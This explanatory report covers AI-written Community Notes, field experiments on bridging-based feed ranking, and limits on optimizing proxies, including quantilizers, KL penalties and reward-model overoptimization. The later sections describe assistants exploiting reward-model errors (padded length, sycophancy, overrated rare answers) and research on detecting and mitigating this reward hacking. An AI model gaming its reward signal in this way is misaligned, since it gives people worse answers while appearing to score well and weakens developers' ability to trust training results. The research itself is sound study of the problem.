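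AI's share of the notes has grown rapidly. An early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10% of the notes that became visible each day. The R Street Institute put the AI share at 13.9% for the seven months to March 2026. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Miller and colleagues report that in June a single system, the Community Writer built by X's Community Notes team, wrote 52% of them.

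Miller and colleagues found that 86% more notes were displayed per day in September 2026 than just before AI began writing them. This is a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not account for the whole increase. Among posts with a visible note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues read the 42% as a sign that volunteers saw the AI note and felt no need for an alternative. Some volunteers may also have stopped writing because AI usually writes a note first. The R Street Institute's data are somewhat reassuring, since people went on writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, but those data end before the AI share reached half.

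Whether AI notes are better than human ones depends on the comparison. In the R Street Institute's data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. But those rates aren't directly comparable, because AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. People had usually written first, and their notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. This put the AI notes at a disadvantage because the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings.

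To separate quality from timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This advantage was small but statistically significant, while the difference in the share of notes that would have appeared was not significant. Raters' comments suggest that the AI notes benefit from more neutral language and better sources. In the R Street Institute's data, raters' most common complaint was that a note wasn't needed. They gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those of human notes. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

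The Community Writer also optimizes directly for the bridging score. One model predicts which posts will get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then draft up to three candidates each, and further models, some trained on past ratings, discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After a note is submitted, another model monitors its ratings and can delete it after as few as three. This resembles training an assistant with a reward model, except that approval has to come from both camps and real people make the final decision on each note. Those safeguards should stop partisan notes more reliably than plausible errors that both camps would miss. Allen and colleagues found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but they published this in 2024, before AI writers joined.

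### When the camps do not agree

Critics complain that a rule requiring agreement fails where corrections matter most. In the three days before the 2024 US election, fewer than 6% of roughly 15,000 notes reached helpful status, according to Poynter (2024), a journalism institute. Only about 13% of the notes were about the election, so disagreement over the vote can't explain most of that failure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of accurate notes on the election never appeared. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute the problem to the algorithm itself and found that accurate notes are less likely to succeed on more polarizing subjects. Organized groups can make matters worse. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel owner who asked subscribers to vote down a note that X was already displaying.

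One defence is that many notes fail for lack of attention. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. The R Street Institute estimates that if volunteers rated the 7,040 AI notes that were only short of ratings, X would display about 6,200 more AI notes. That estimate assumes unrated notes are as good as those that already have a verdict, which is doubtful if people are quicker to rate notes on clear-cut cases. The institute's figures also imply that about 22,500 AI notes were waiting in total. By its account, the rule against polarized ratings had blocked all but the 7,040, or more than two-thirds of the total.

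Defenders can also point out that the rule is supposed to withhold notes that please only one side. Twitter had already tried counting votes, and contributors voted along party lines. A note that fails the bridging rule leaves the post as it was, whereas a partisan note displayed as a correction could discredit accurate notes. This is a good argument for using bridging to decide which notes deserve X's endorsement, but a weaker one for relying on notes alone, because the false claims that divide people most sharply are the most likely to stay uncorrected.

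Better writing may reduce the problem. In the R Street Institute's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects, compared with 5.7% of human notes. On war and conflict, the figures were 13.2% and 7.1%. The institute concludes that AI can extend corrections to contested topics. Li and Bakker's results suggest a smaller gain, because a note on a divisive post needs support from both sides. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

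## Bridging and related re-ranking of feeds: the field experiments

X can wait to show a community note until people on both sides have rated it, but a feed has to rank posts within a second or two, and many of those posts are too new to have any reactions. Researchers and platforms have therefore built bridging signals for feeds in three ways.

The most direct measure of bridging is observed approval: the platform checks whether people who usually disagree have both liked a post or comment. This comes closest to Ovadya's proposal, but it requires many reactions from each group and a record of who belongs to which. A language classifier scores the wording instead. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained classifiers on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments to detect qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. These classifiers can score a post before anyone has seen it, but a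 polite post may still bore or annoy half its readers. A platform can also ask a large language model how an average Republican and an average Democrat would rate the post. This requires no data about users, but its accuracy depends on how well the model represents the two parties.

### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers and language-model guesses on Facebook, Reddit and X without the companies' help. Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, it intercepted the first batch of posts, usually up to 50, and sent the text to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts and returned the batch. The control group's feeds also went through the server but came back unchanged, so slower loading cannot explain any difference between the groups.

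The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election. After each person had spent at least two weeks with an unaltered feed, the researchers randomly assigned them to the control group or to one of five rankers. The researchers chose two of the rankers themselves and took the other three from a competition judged by academic experts.

*Uprank Bridging* sorts posts and comments by the average of six Jigsaw scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracts points:

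Score = B − ½D − ½T

B is the bridging average, D is an average for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T is an average for insults, threats and similar abuse. Suppose a well-argued tirade scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for abuse, while a mild remark scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on the same measures. The first ranker puts the tirade above the remark, but the second scores them 0.15 and 0.30 and reverses the order. Both rankers moved posts by about 30% of the batch, or 15 places out of 50. The team had also planned to reward "nuance", but dropped that classifier because it had mostly learned to recognize long comments.

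*Diverse Approval* replaces posts about politics and social issues with others that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, predicts both Republicans and Democrats will value. The model rates each possible replacement from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and an average Democrat, and the lower rating is the post's score. A post rated 5 and 2 therefore ranks below one rated 3 and 3. The researchers did not systematically check these ratings against real Republicans and Democrats.

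*Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. *Add News* devotes up to 15% of the feed to stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, on subjects the user already reads about. It doesn't favor stories that people on both sides approve of, so it is not bridging in Ovadya's sense.

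The main target was *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Participants rated each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and said how comfortable they were having friends from it. The researchers combined these answers into one index. They also asked whether participants had recently had good or bad experiences on each platform, and recorded active minutes. In the table, attitudes and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and a dagger marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

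| Ranker | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
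| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations overall, including a drop of 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this drop with the long-run rise in American polarization of about 0.6 degrees a year, which makes it equal to about two and a half years of that rise. Well-being did not measurably change, and the estimate rules out an average change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. The rankers also did not significantly change empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. *Add News* did not improve news knowledge, although its designers intended it to.

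### How much weight the results can bear

The fall in polarization is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes. If the rankers had affected none of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. A strict correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005. The published estimates and standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.02 for polarization, which does not meet that threshold, and about 0.002 for reported experience, which does. The best-supported change in the survey answers is therefore that reported experience got slightly worse. The evidence for the 1.5-degree figure is weaker than for either outcome, because on its own it is not significant at the 5% level.

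All five rankers' estimates point toward less polarization, which supports a real effect. But the estimates use largely the same control group, so a chance drift among those users would push all five in the same direction. Scores on the index also improve when people either warm toward the other party or cool toward their own, so someone who came to dislike both parties equally would score as perfectly unpolarized. Participants warmed slightly toward the other party and cooled by about as much toward their own, and neither change was significant by itself.

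The analysis covers 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension. These people kept it for a week, but only 3,739 of them answered the last survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankers, so the losses probably don't bias the comparison between groups. They do make it harder to apply the results to people who wouldn't keep a research extension for months.

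The claim that the effect lasts also calls for caution. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's announcement, argues that six months was long enough for the novelty to wear off, but the polarization estimate combines the January survey with an earlier one that drew more answers. At the time of that earlier survey, the week before the election, three of the rankers had been running for about a month, and for only one or two weeks on Facebook.

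Jigsaw partly funded the two rankers that use its classifiers, and its employees helped build them. One of these rankers produced one of the two significant falls in polarization. This possible conflict of interest is less of a concern because the outcomes were registered in advance and people outside Jigsaw analysed the data.

The published averages for time spent probably don't cover all five rankers. They match the estimate for the two Jigsaw-based rankers to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, although *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by half a minute a day. A simple average of the five rows in the table gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The likely cause is the statistical model, which compares people only with others who enrolled on the same day and have the same starting date. The researchers gave the control group the starting date of the Jigsaw-based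 rankers, so the other three, which launched a month later, had few control users to be compared with. The polarization average comes from a different model and does match the five rows.

Some rankers still raised time spent on X, which is surprising because one would expect a platform's own ranking to be hard to beat on that measure. Stray and colleagues don't know why this happened on X but not on Facebook or Reddit. Participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X in the monitored browser, so the changes are small in minutes but not in proportion. Based on the published averages, time spent fell by roughly 7% on Facebook and rose by roughly 11% on X.

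The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker. Their extension could not change feeds on phones, and they accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer, so some participants saw mostly unaltered feeds. On a whole platform, less polarized users might also share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently to suit the new ranking. These expectations are reasonable, but an experiment that alters scattered individual feeds cannot test whether people would change what they share or write in these ways.

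### Demoting hostility on X

The Challenge leaves open whether promoting constructive posts or demoting hostile ones produced the effect on polarization. *Uprank Bridging* had no significant effect until the researchers added penalties for hostility, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025, reports an earlier experiment that tested demotion alone. The researchers used a similar extension to rearrange the "For You" feeds of X users.

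Their signal built on work such as *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes into a ranking objective. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

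The researchers ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 participants finished. After three days of normal use, the researchers moved polarizing posts far down the feeds of one treatment group for a week, while adding extra ones to the feeds of the other. Each treatment group had its own control group.

| | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
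| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, survey afterwards | +2.1 degrees (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger, measured in the feed on a 100-point scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, measured in the feed on a 100-point scale | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The opposite results are good evidence that the posts themselves affect how people feel about the other party, because a flaw in one experiment would not easily produce the opposite result in the other. Participants are also unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% had noticed no effect of the extension. But both intervals for warmth come close to zero, and the changes in emotion had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The first group probably also saw less political content overall, because about a third of the political posts in participants'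 feeds counted as polarizing, and this could explain some of the benefit.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, sessions, likes or reposts, but they had too few participants to rule out large changes. The repost rate was 0.74% of posts in the control group and 0.46% in the group shown fewer polarizing posts. A platform would notice a drop of that size, more than a third, if it were real.

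The Challenge's 1.5 degrees and Piccardi's 2.1 measure different things, although Stray and colleagues treat them as similar results. Piccardi's figure is added warmth toward the other party. The Challenge's is a narrowing of the gap between feelings toward the two parties, and about half of it seems to come from people cooling toward their own side. Both effects are in the same direction and are consistent with the idea that hostile posts do more harm than constructive ones do good. Both may also depend on X. Among Challenge participants who hadn't used X in the weeks before treatment, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant.

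### Turning down extreme users on Bluesky

A ranker can also take into account who produces and promotes content. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) shows why this might matter. In the experiment, people chose news articles from a ranked list and could highlight the ones they clicked, much like pressing "share". People with extreme views highlighted more. When the ranking gave a large bonus for highlights and grouped readers by political side, the articles that extreme readers preferred rose in the list for moderates on the same side, who then clicked on them more. The experiment measured what people read, not whether their attitudes changed.

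*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady et al., 2026) tested a way to break this loop on Bluesky. That social network lets outsiders supply their own feeds, so the researchers could replace the whole ranking instead of rearranging what a company's system had already selected. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to extreme political users, limited very frequent posters, reduced toxic posts and promoted constructive ones.

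The figures come from a study summary on Fabio Giglietto's website. The new feed contained 6 to 7% less moralized, emotional and group-against-group content than the engagement-based one. It made participants better at judging what others consider acceptable in political discussion, and they enjoyed Bluesky as much as before or more. It did not significantly reduce hostility between the parties. After the election, the engagement-based feed raised perceived dislike of the other party by about 4.5 points and made Bluesky less enjoyable.

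The Bluesky study could not rule out the effects found in the two extension experiments, although its result appears to contradict them. Brady and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.20 standard deviations, about seven times what the Challenge found. Their treatment was also mild compared with removing nine-tenths of polarizing posts. According to Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, the chronological feed also gave people a good experience with less contentious content, so some of the improvement may come from dropping engagement ranking rather than from the new algorithm.

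Enjoyment did not fall among Bluesky users, but reported experience fell in the Challenge, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into the feed, and Stray and colleagues suspect that these posts displaced material people valued. But *Diverse Approval* did much the same without a significant fall, so unfamiliar accounts can't fully explain the result. Rearranging posts that the platform has already picked for a user looks safer than adding new ones.

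### What happens to controversial subjects

A ranker that favours agreement may favour subjects on which people agree. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the top-ranked sites, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

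The problem comes from comparing all posts on a single scale. Suppose a feed has room for two of these four posts, and each post's bridging score is its approval rate in the camp that likes it less.

| Post | Approval, left | Approval, right | Bridging score | Overall rank | Rank within topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato-growing tips | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Video of a garden pond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2 | 2 |
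| Careful article on abortion law | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| Insulting post about abortion | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 | 2 |

If all posts are ranked together by bridging score, gardening posts fill the feed. The careful abortion article appeals almost equally to both camps and scores far higher than the insulting post, but it scores lower than a post about tomatoes. Bridging would then reduce conflict by removing politics from the feed, which was not Ovadya's aim. Groups that depend on public attention to a disputed grievance would lose the most.

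If a platform wants to keep a range of topics in the feed, Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging take topic into account. The platform could compare abortion posts only with other abortion posts and give each topic a share of the feed. In the example, the tomato tips and the careful article would both appear. Writers would still have an incentive to write for both camps, but the platform would have to decide where one topic ends and what share each should get. If it treats all of politics as one topic, articles about road repairs will displace articles about abortion.

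*Diverse Approval*, which some of the same researchers helped design, already worked roughly this way. It replaced political posts only with other political posts and kept political posts at 15% or more of each batch. These rules kept politics in the feed but did not ensure that any particular political dispute stayed there. From mid-November it also excluded state and local politics to focus on issues of national interest.

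### What the platforms have deployed

Facebook has used observed approval to rank comments, favouring those that people from different groups engaged with. Stray and colleagues cite a leaked internal document about this signal in a footnote but give no results. Bridging is easier in comments than in the main feed. Comments under one post mostly concern the same subject, so a comment about abortion competes with other comments about abortion. A popular post can also collect enough reactions from each camp to measure agreement directly.

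Jigsaw's older toxicity classifier is widely used in comment moderation, but to filter out abuse rather than to promote agreement. The public evidence on main feeds comes from researchers outside the platforms. In the Challenge and in Piccardi's experiment, researchers altered feeds through the user's browser, while Brady's team built its own feed. None of these experiments ranked posts by the approval that real people in both camps had already given them, a method whose longest record is in Community Notes.

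The public doesn't know how much weight Facebook gave its comment signal, how long it kept the signal, or whether commenters became more civil. Outsiders also can't tell whether other large platforms have tried bridging in their main feeds and abandoned it. The extension experiments leave open whether people would post differently if the ranking changed for everyone around them too. A platform could test this by changing the ranking for everyone in some regions, on phones as well as computers.

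GreenEarth, the next project by Stray and several colleagues, is open-source ranking software for Bluesky and other apps on the same technical standard. It would let users choose a bridging feed or build one without waiting for the large companies to offer it. People who choose a bridging feed will differ from those who don't, so the feed's effect on polarization will be harder to measure than its popularity.

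## Limits on how hard a proxy is optimized

A company can also keep its current proxy and optimize it less strongly. This can help because a proxy and a goal often agree over the ordinary range of options but diverge at the extremes. For instance, among typical answers from an AI assistant, the longer ones may be better, so a reward model learns to favour length. Training that optimizes strongly for the reward model's score then produces answers far longer than any that people rated, and past some point the extra length is padding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions that this happened in experiments at OpenAI.

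A limit helps when higher scores stop bringing higher true value, as happens with length, but it does not help with every kind of error. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, and the goal and noise are independent and normally distributed. An option's expected true value then rises steadily with its score, at a rate of Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better on average. Selecting harder always improves the expected result here, so a limit would give up some of the gain.

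### Choosing at random among the best options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, and picks at random from the top fraction q of it, ranked by score, whereas a maximizer takes the option with the highest score. The ranking favors useful actions, while actions that are bizarre under the base distribution stay rare.

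An option with probability p under the base distribution has probability p/q if it falls in the top fraction, and zero otherwise. No option can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. As long as harm is never negative, it follows that:

Expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions. The one with the highest score causes 1,000 units of harm, and the rest cause none.

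| Rule | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any action at random | 0.1% | 1 |
| Pick at random from the top 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Pick at random from the top 1% | 10% | 100 |
| Take the highest score | 100% | 1,000 |

The bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows which action is harmful. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among rules that limit harm in this way.

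The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution, and it weakens over a series of decisions. If serious harm takes three bad steps in a row, and the base distribution takes each with a probability of 1%, the harm occurs once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could take each step with a probability of 10%, which would make the harm a thousand times as likely, compared with at most ten times for a single decision. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. The rule also doesn't help if nearly everything in the top fraction is harmful, because it chooses at random from that fraction.

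A feed could use the same idea. If a platform shows the 20 posts with the highest predicted engagement out of 1,700 candidates, each of those posts is 85 times as likely to appear as in a random draw. If the platform instead drew 20 posts at random from the top 170, each of the 170 would be 10 times as likely to appear, and a clickbait post with a very high score would appear in about 12% of feeds instead of all of them. But the 1,700 candidates are a doubtful base distribution, since they include posts from strangers that another algorithm selected.

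### Limiting the distance from the starting point

AI developers more often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. They measure the distance as *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). To calculate it, they find how many times as likely training has made each answer the trained model gives, then average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of options makes each of them ten times as likely, so its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

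The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training objective, in which λ is a weight the developer chooses:

Average reward-model score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The best possible solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means more optimization pressure. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the reward model scores almost all answers correctly but overrates a few rare bad ones. Suppose an assistant gives a bad answer one time in 1,000, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above a good one.

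| KL weight (λ) | Share of bad answers after training |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

The error has little effect over most of this range, but then it dominates. A developer who had tested weights only down to 0.5 would have had little warning.

*Best-of-n* selection leaves the model as it is. The assistant writes n answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The KL divergence depends only on n:

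KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16. It grows only logarithmically, so even strong selection with n = 1,000 gives only 5.9 nats. No answer can become more than n times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's bound on harm applies here too, with n in place of 1/q.

### The overoptimization curve

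Measuring how far an assistant can be optimized against a reward model before its answers get worse requires knowing the true reward at every step, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized an assistant against one of these proxies and checked the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

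The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. For best-of-n selection, the true reward followed a simple formula, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy:

True reward = d(a − bd)

The a term is the benefit of selecting, and the b term is the damage from the proxy's errors at high scores. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the reward is a²/(4b), and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2:

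| Answers compared (n) | KL, in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

In this example, the first 16 answers capture nine-tenths of the possible gain, and the next 132 add the rest. Stopping well short of the peak therefore gives up little of that gain, which is the best practical argument for a limit. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

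Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, followed a different curve, d(a − b log d), which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It also needed a much higher KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward. A KL limit that suits one method can therefore be badly wrong for the other, and a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour a lot while staying under a low KL limit.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so developers could optimize against them for longer. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the assistant larger did not worsen overoptimization. These results cover the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between what raters approve of and what is good for them. That second gap causes sycophancy, so real assistants could peak earlier than the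 curve suggests.

### What later work has confirmed and corrected

Researchers have found the same rise and fall in other settings. Some newer methods train an assistant directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits those methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

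The KL penalty has a weaker record than the curve. In the 2022 experiments, it worked much like stopping the training early. The true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and for a given true reward, the penalized models had a more inflated proxy score. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings, but a recent result is consistent with it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against small judge models that had learned to imitate a larger one. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the scores they gave rose while the larger judge's fell. KL weights between 0.001 and 0.1 did not prevent this.

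There is also a theoretical reason why a penalty can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the outcome depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose one answer in t² gets a score that is too high by at least t points. Training could then leave nearly all of the assistant's behaviour alone and make only the most overrated answers more common:

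| Size of the error (t) | Share of such answers before | Share after | Rise in average score | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | At least 10 points | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | At least 10 points | 0.00015 |

The average score rises by at least 10 points with almost no increase in KL divergence, while at least 99% of the answers are no better than before. A tighter KL budget doesn't prevent this, because the assistant can exploit rarer and larger errors. A quantilizer chooses at random among answers above a score threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, those answers also become no better than average as the threshold rises, so the quantilizer would still limit the harm but would lose its benefit.

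Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty allows real gains if the errors are *light-tailed*, as in a normal distribution, and unrelated to quality. They tested two open reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed. A search for text that one of them would overrate found little to exploit. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points and increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats. This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors and quality are unrelated. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

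A different correction concerns the size of the budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimize, given the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. In their model the quality of answers is normally distributed, K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons. The possible gain is then roughly proportional to:

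√(min(K, log M))

If the optimization budget K is below log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the developer is missing available improvements. Above log M, the data can't guide further optimization, and continuing risks selecting for errors. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, only about doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6.

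Aouad and colleagues tested this on proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. When the labels were free of noise, the square root of log M accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the highest true reward that each proxy could deliver. Plain log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The experiments only selected and reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and the researchers name human preferences and actual training as the next things to test.

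Some of the newest research aims to repair the proxy so that limits are less necessary. In the example with one bad answer in 1,000, a hundred expert labels on typical answers would have less than a 10% chance of including a bad one. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead collect labels on answers that the optimized model might produce, use them to correct the judge, and then optimize. On clinical notes and a sycophancy task, this reduced exploitation of the judge, while labels on typical answers did not. Their theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which they admit usually can't be checked. Baldo and colleagues have a language model read the assistant's answers during training and write penalties for habits that the reward model seems to overrate. With these penalties, training could continue longer and ended with better benchmark results.

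Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human judgements as the assistant changes. If the 2022 formula holds in every round, k evenly spaced rounds of retraining move the peak k times as far out. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds. Each round also needs new labels and another training run.

### Chronological feeds

On social media the bluntest limit is a chronological feed, which drops the engagement predictions and shows recent posts in order. Companies usually test a milder version that keeps some quality filters and some rules against repetitive content. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results of these tests. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Time spent fell much more in the three-month experiments of 2020, so a two-week test would have badly underestimated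 the drop.

The same experiments measured low-quality content, meaning untrustworthy content on Facebook and Instagram and "marginally abusive" posts on Twitter. Its share rose on chronological feeds in every case. People on those feeds also saw less content overall, so the last column of the table estimates the change in the total amount of low-quality content they saw. The estimate assumes that on Facebook and Instagram the number of posts viewed fell in proportion to time spent.

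| Chronological feed | Time spent or posts viewed | Share of low-quality content | Implied total amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | −20% | +70% | +36% |
| Instagram, 2020 | −10% | +20% | +8% |
| Twitter, long-term holdout | −38% | +8% | −33% |

These figures are the main evidence that less selection lets more low-quality posts into feeds. They are weaker evidence for engagement ranking, because the chronological feeds also lost at least some of the ranking terms that push down low-quality posts. When workshop participants compared quality with predicted engagement directly, many found that the two were negatively related. A platform could drop the engagement predictions and keep the quality terms, but none of these experiments tested that.

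A chronological feed also ranks posts by a proxy, recency. An account that posts ten times a day appears in it ten times as often as one that posts once, so spammers and news outlets have a reason to post constantly.

Experiments have not shown that chronological feeds reduce political hostility. The 2020 experiments found no effect on polarization or other political attitudes. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Gauthier and colleagues moved users of X between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Stray and colleagues report that the effects on engagement and political opinions were mixed, and that affective polarization did not change.

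These null results are consistent with the finding that X users felt warmer toward the other party after Piccardi's team removed 90% of the polarizing posts from their feeds. A chronological feed stops promoting such posts but still shows them when someone the user follows writes one. Small effects could also have gone undetected. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was even smaller.

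### Limits on particular signals, subjects and sources

A platform can also relax the optimization only for the topics where it does the most damage. Workshop participants said the conflict between engagement and quality was strongest for political and health content. BuzzFeed found that half of the Facebook posts about the 2016 US election that got the most engagement were misinformation. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts for their predicted comments and shares, and two other platforms at the workshop also had special ranking rules for political and health posts.

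Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5 when it ranks its feed, and then removes the comment term for political posts only. A comment would still add 5 to the score of any other post but nothing to the score of a political post.

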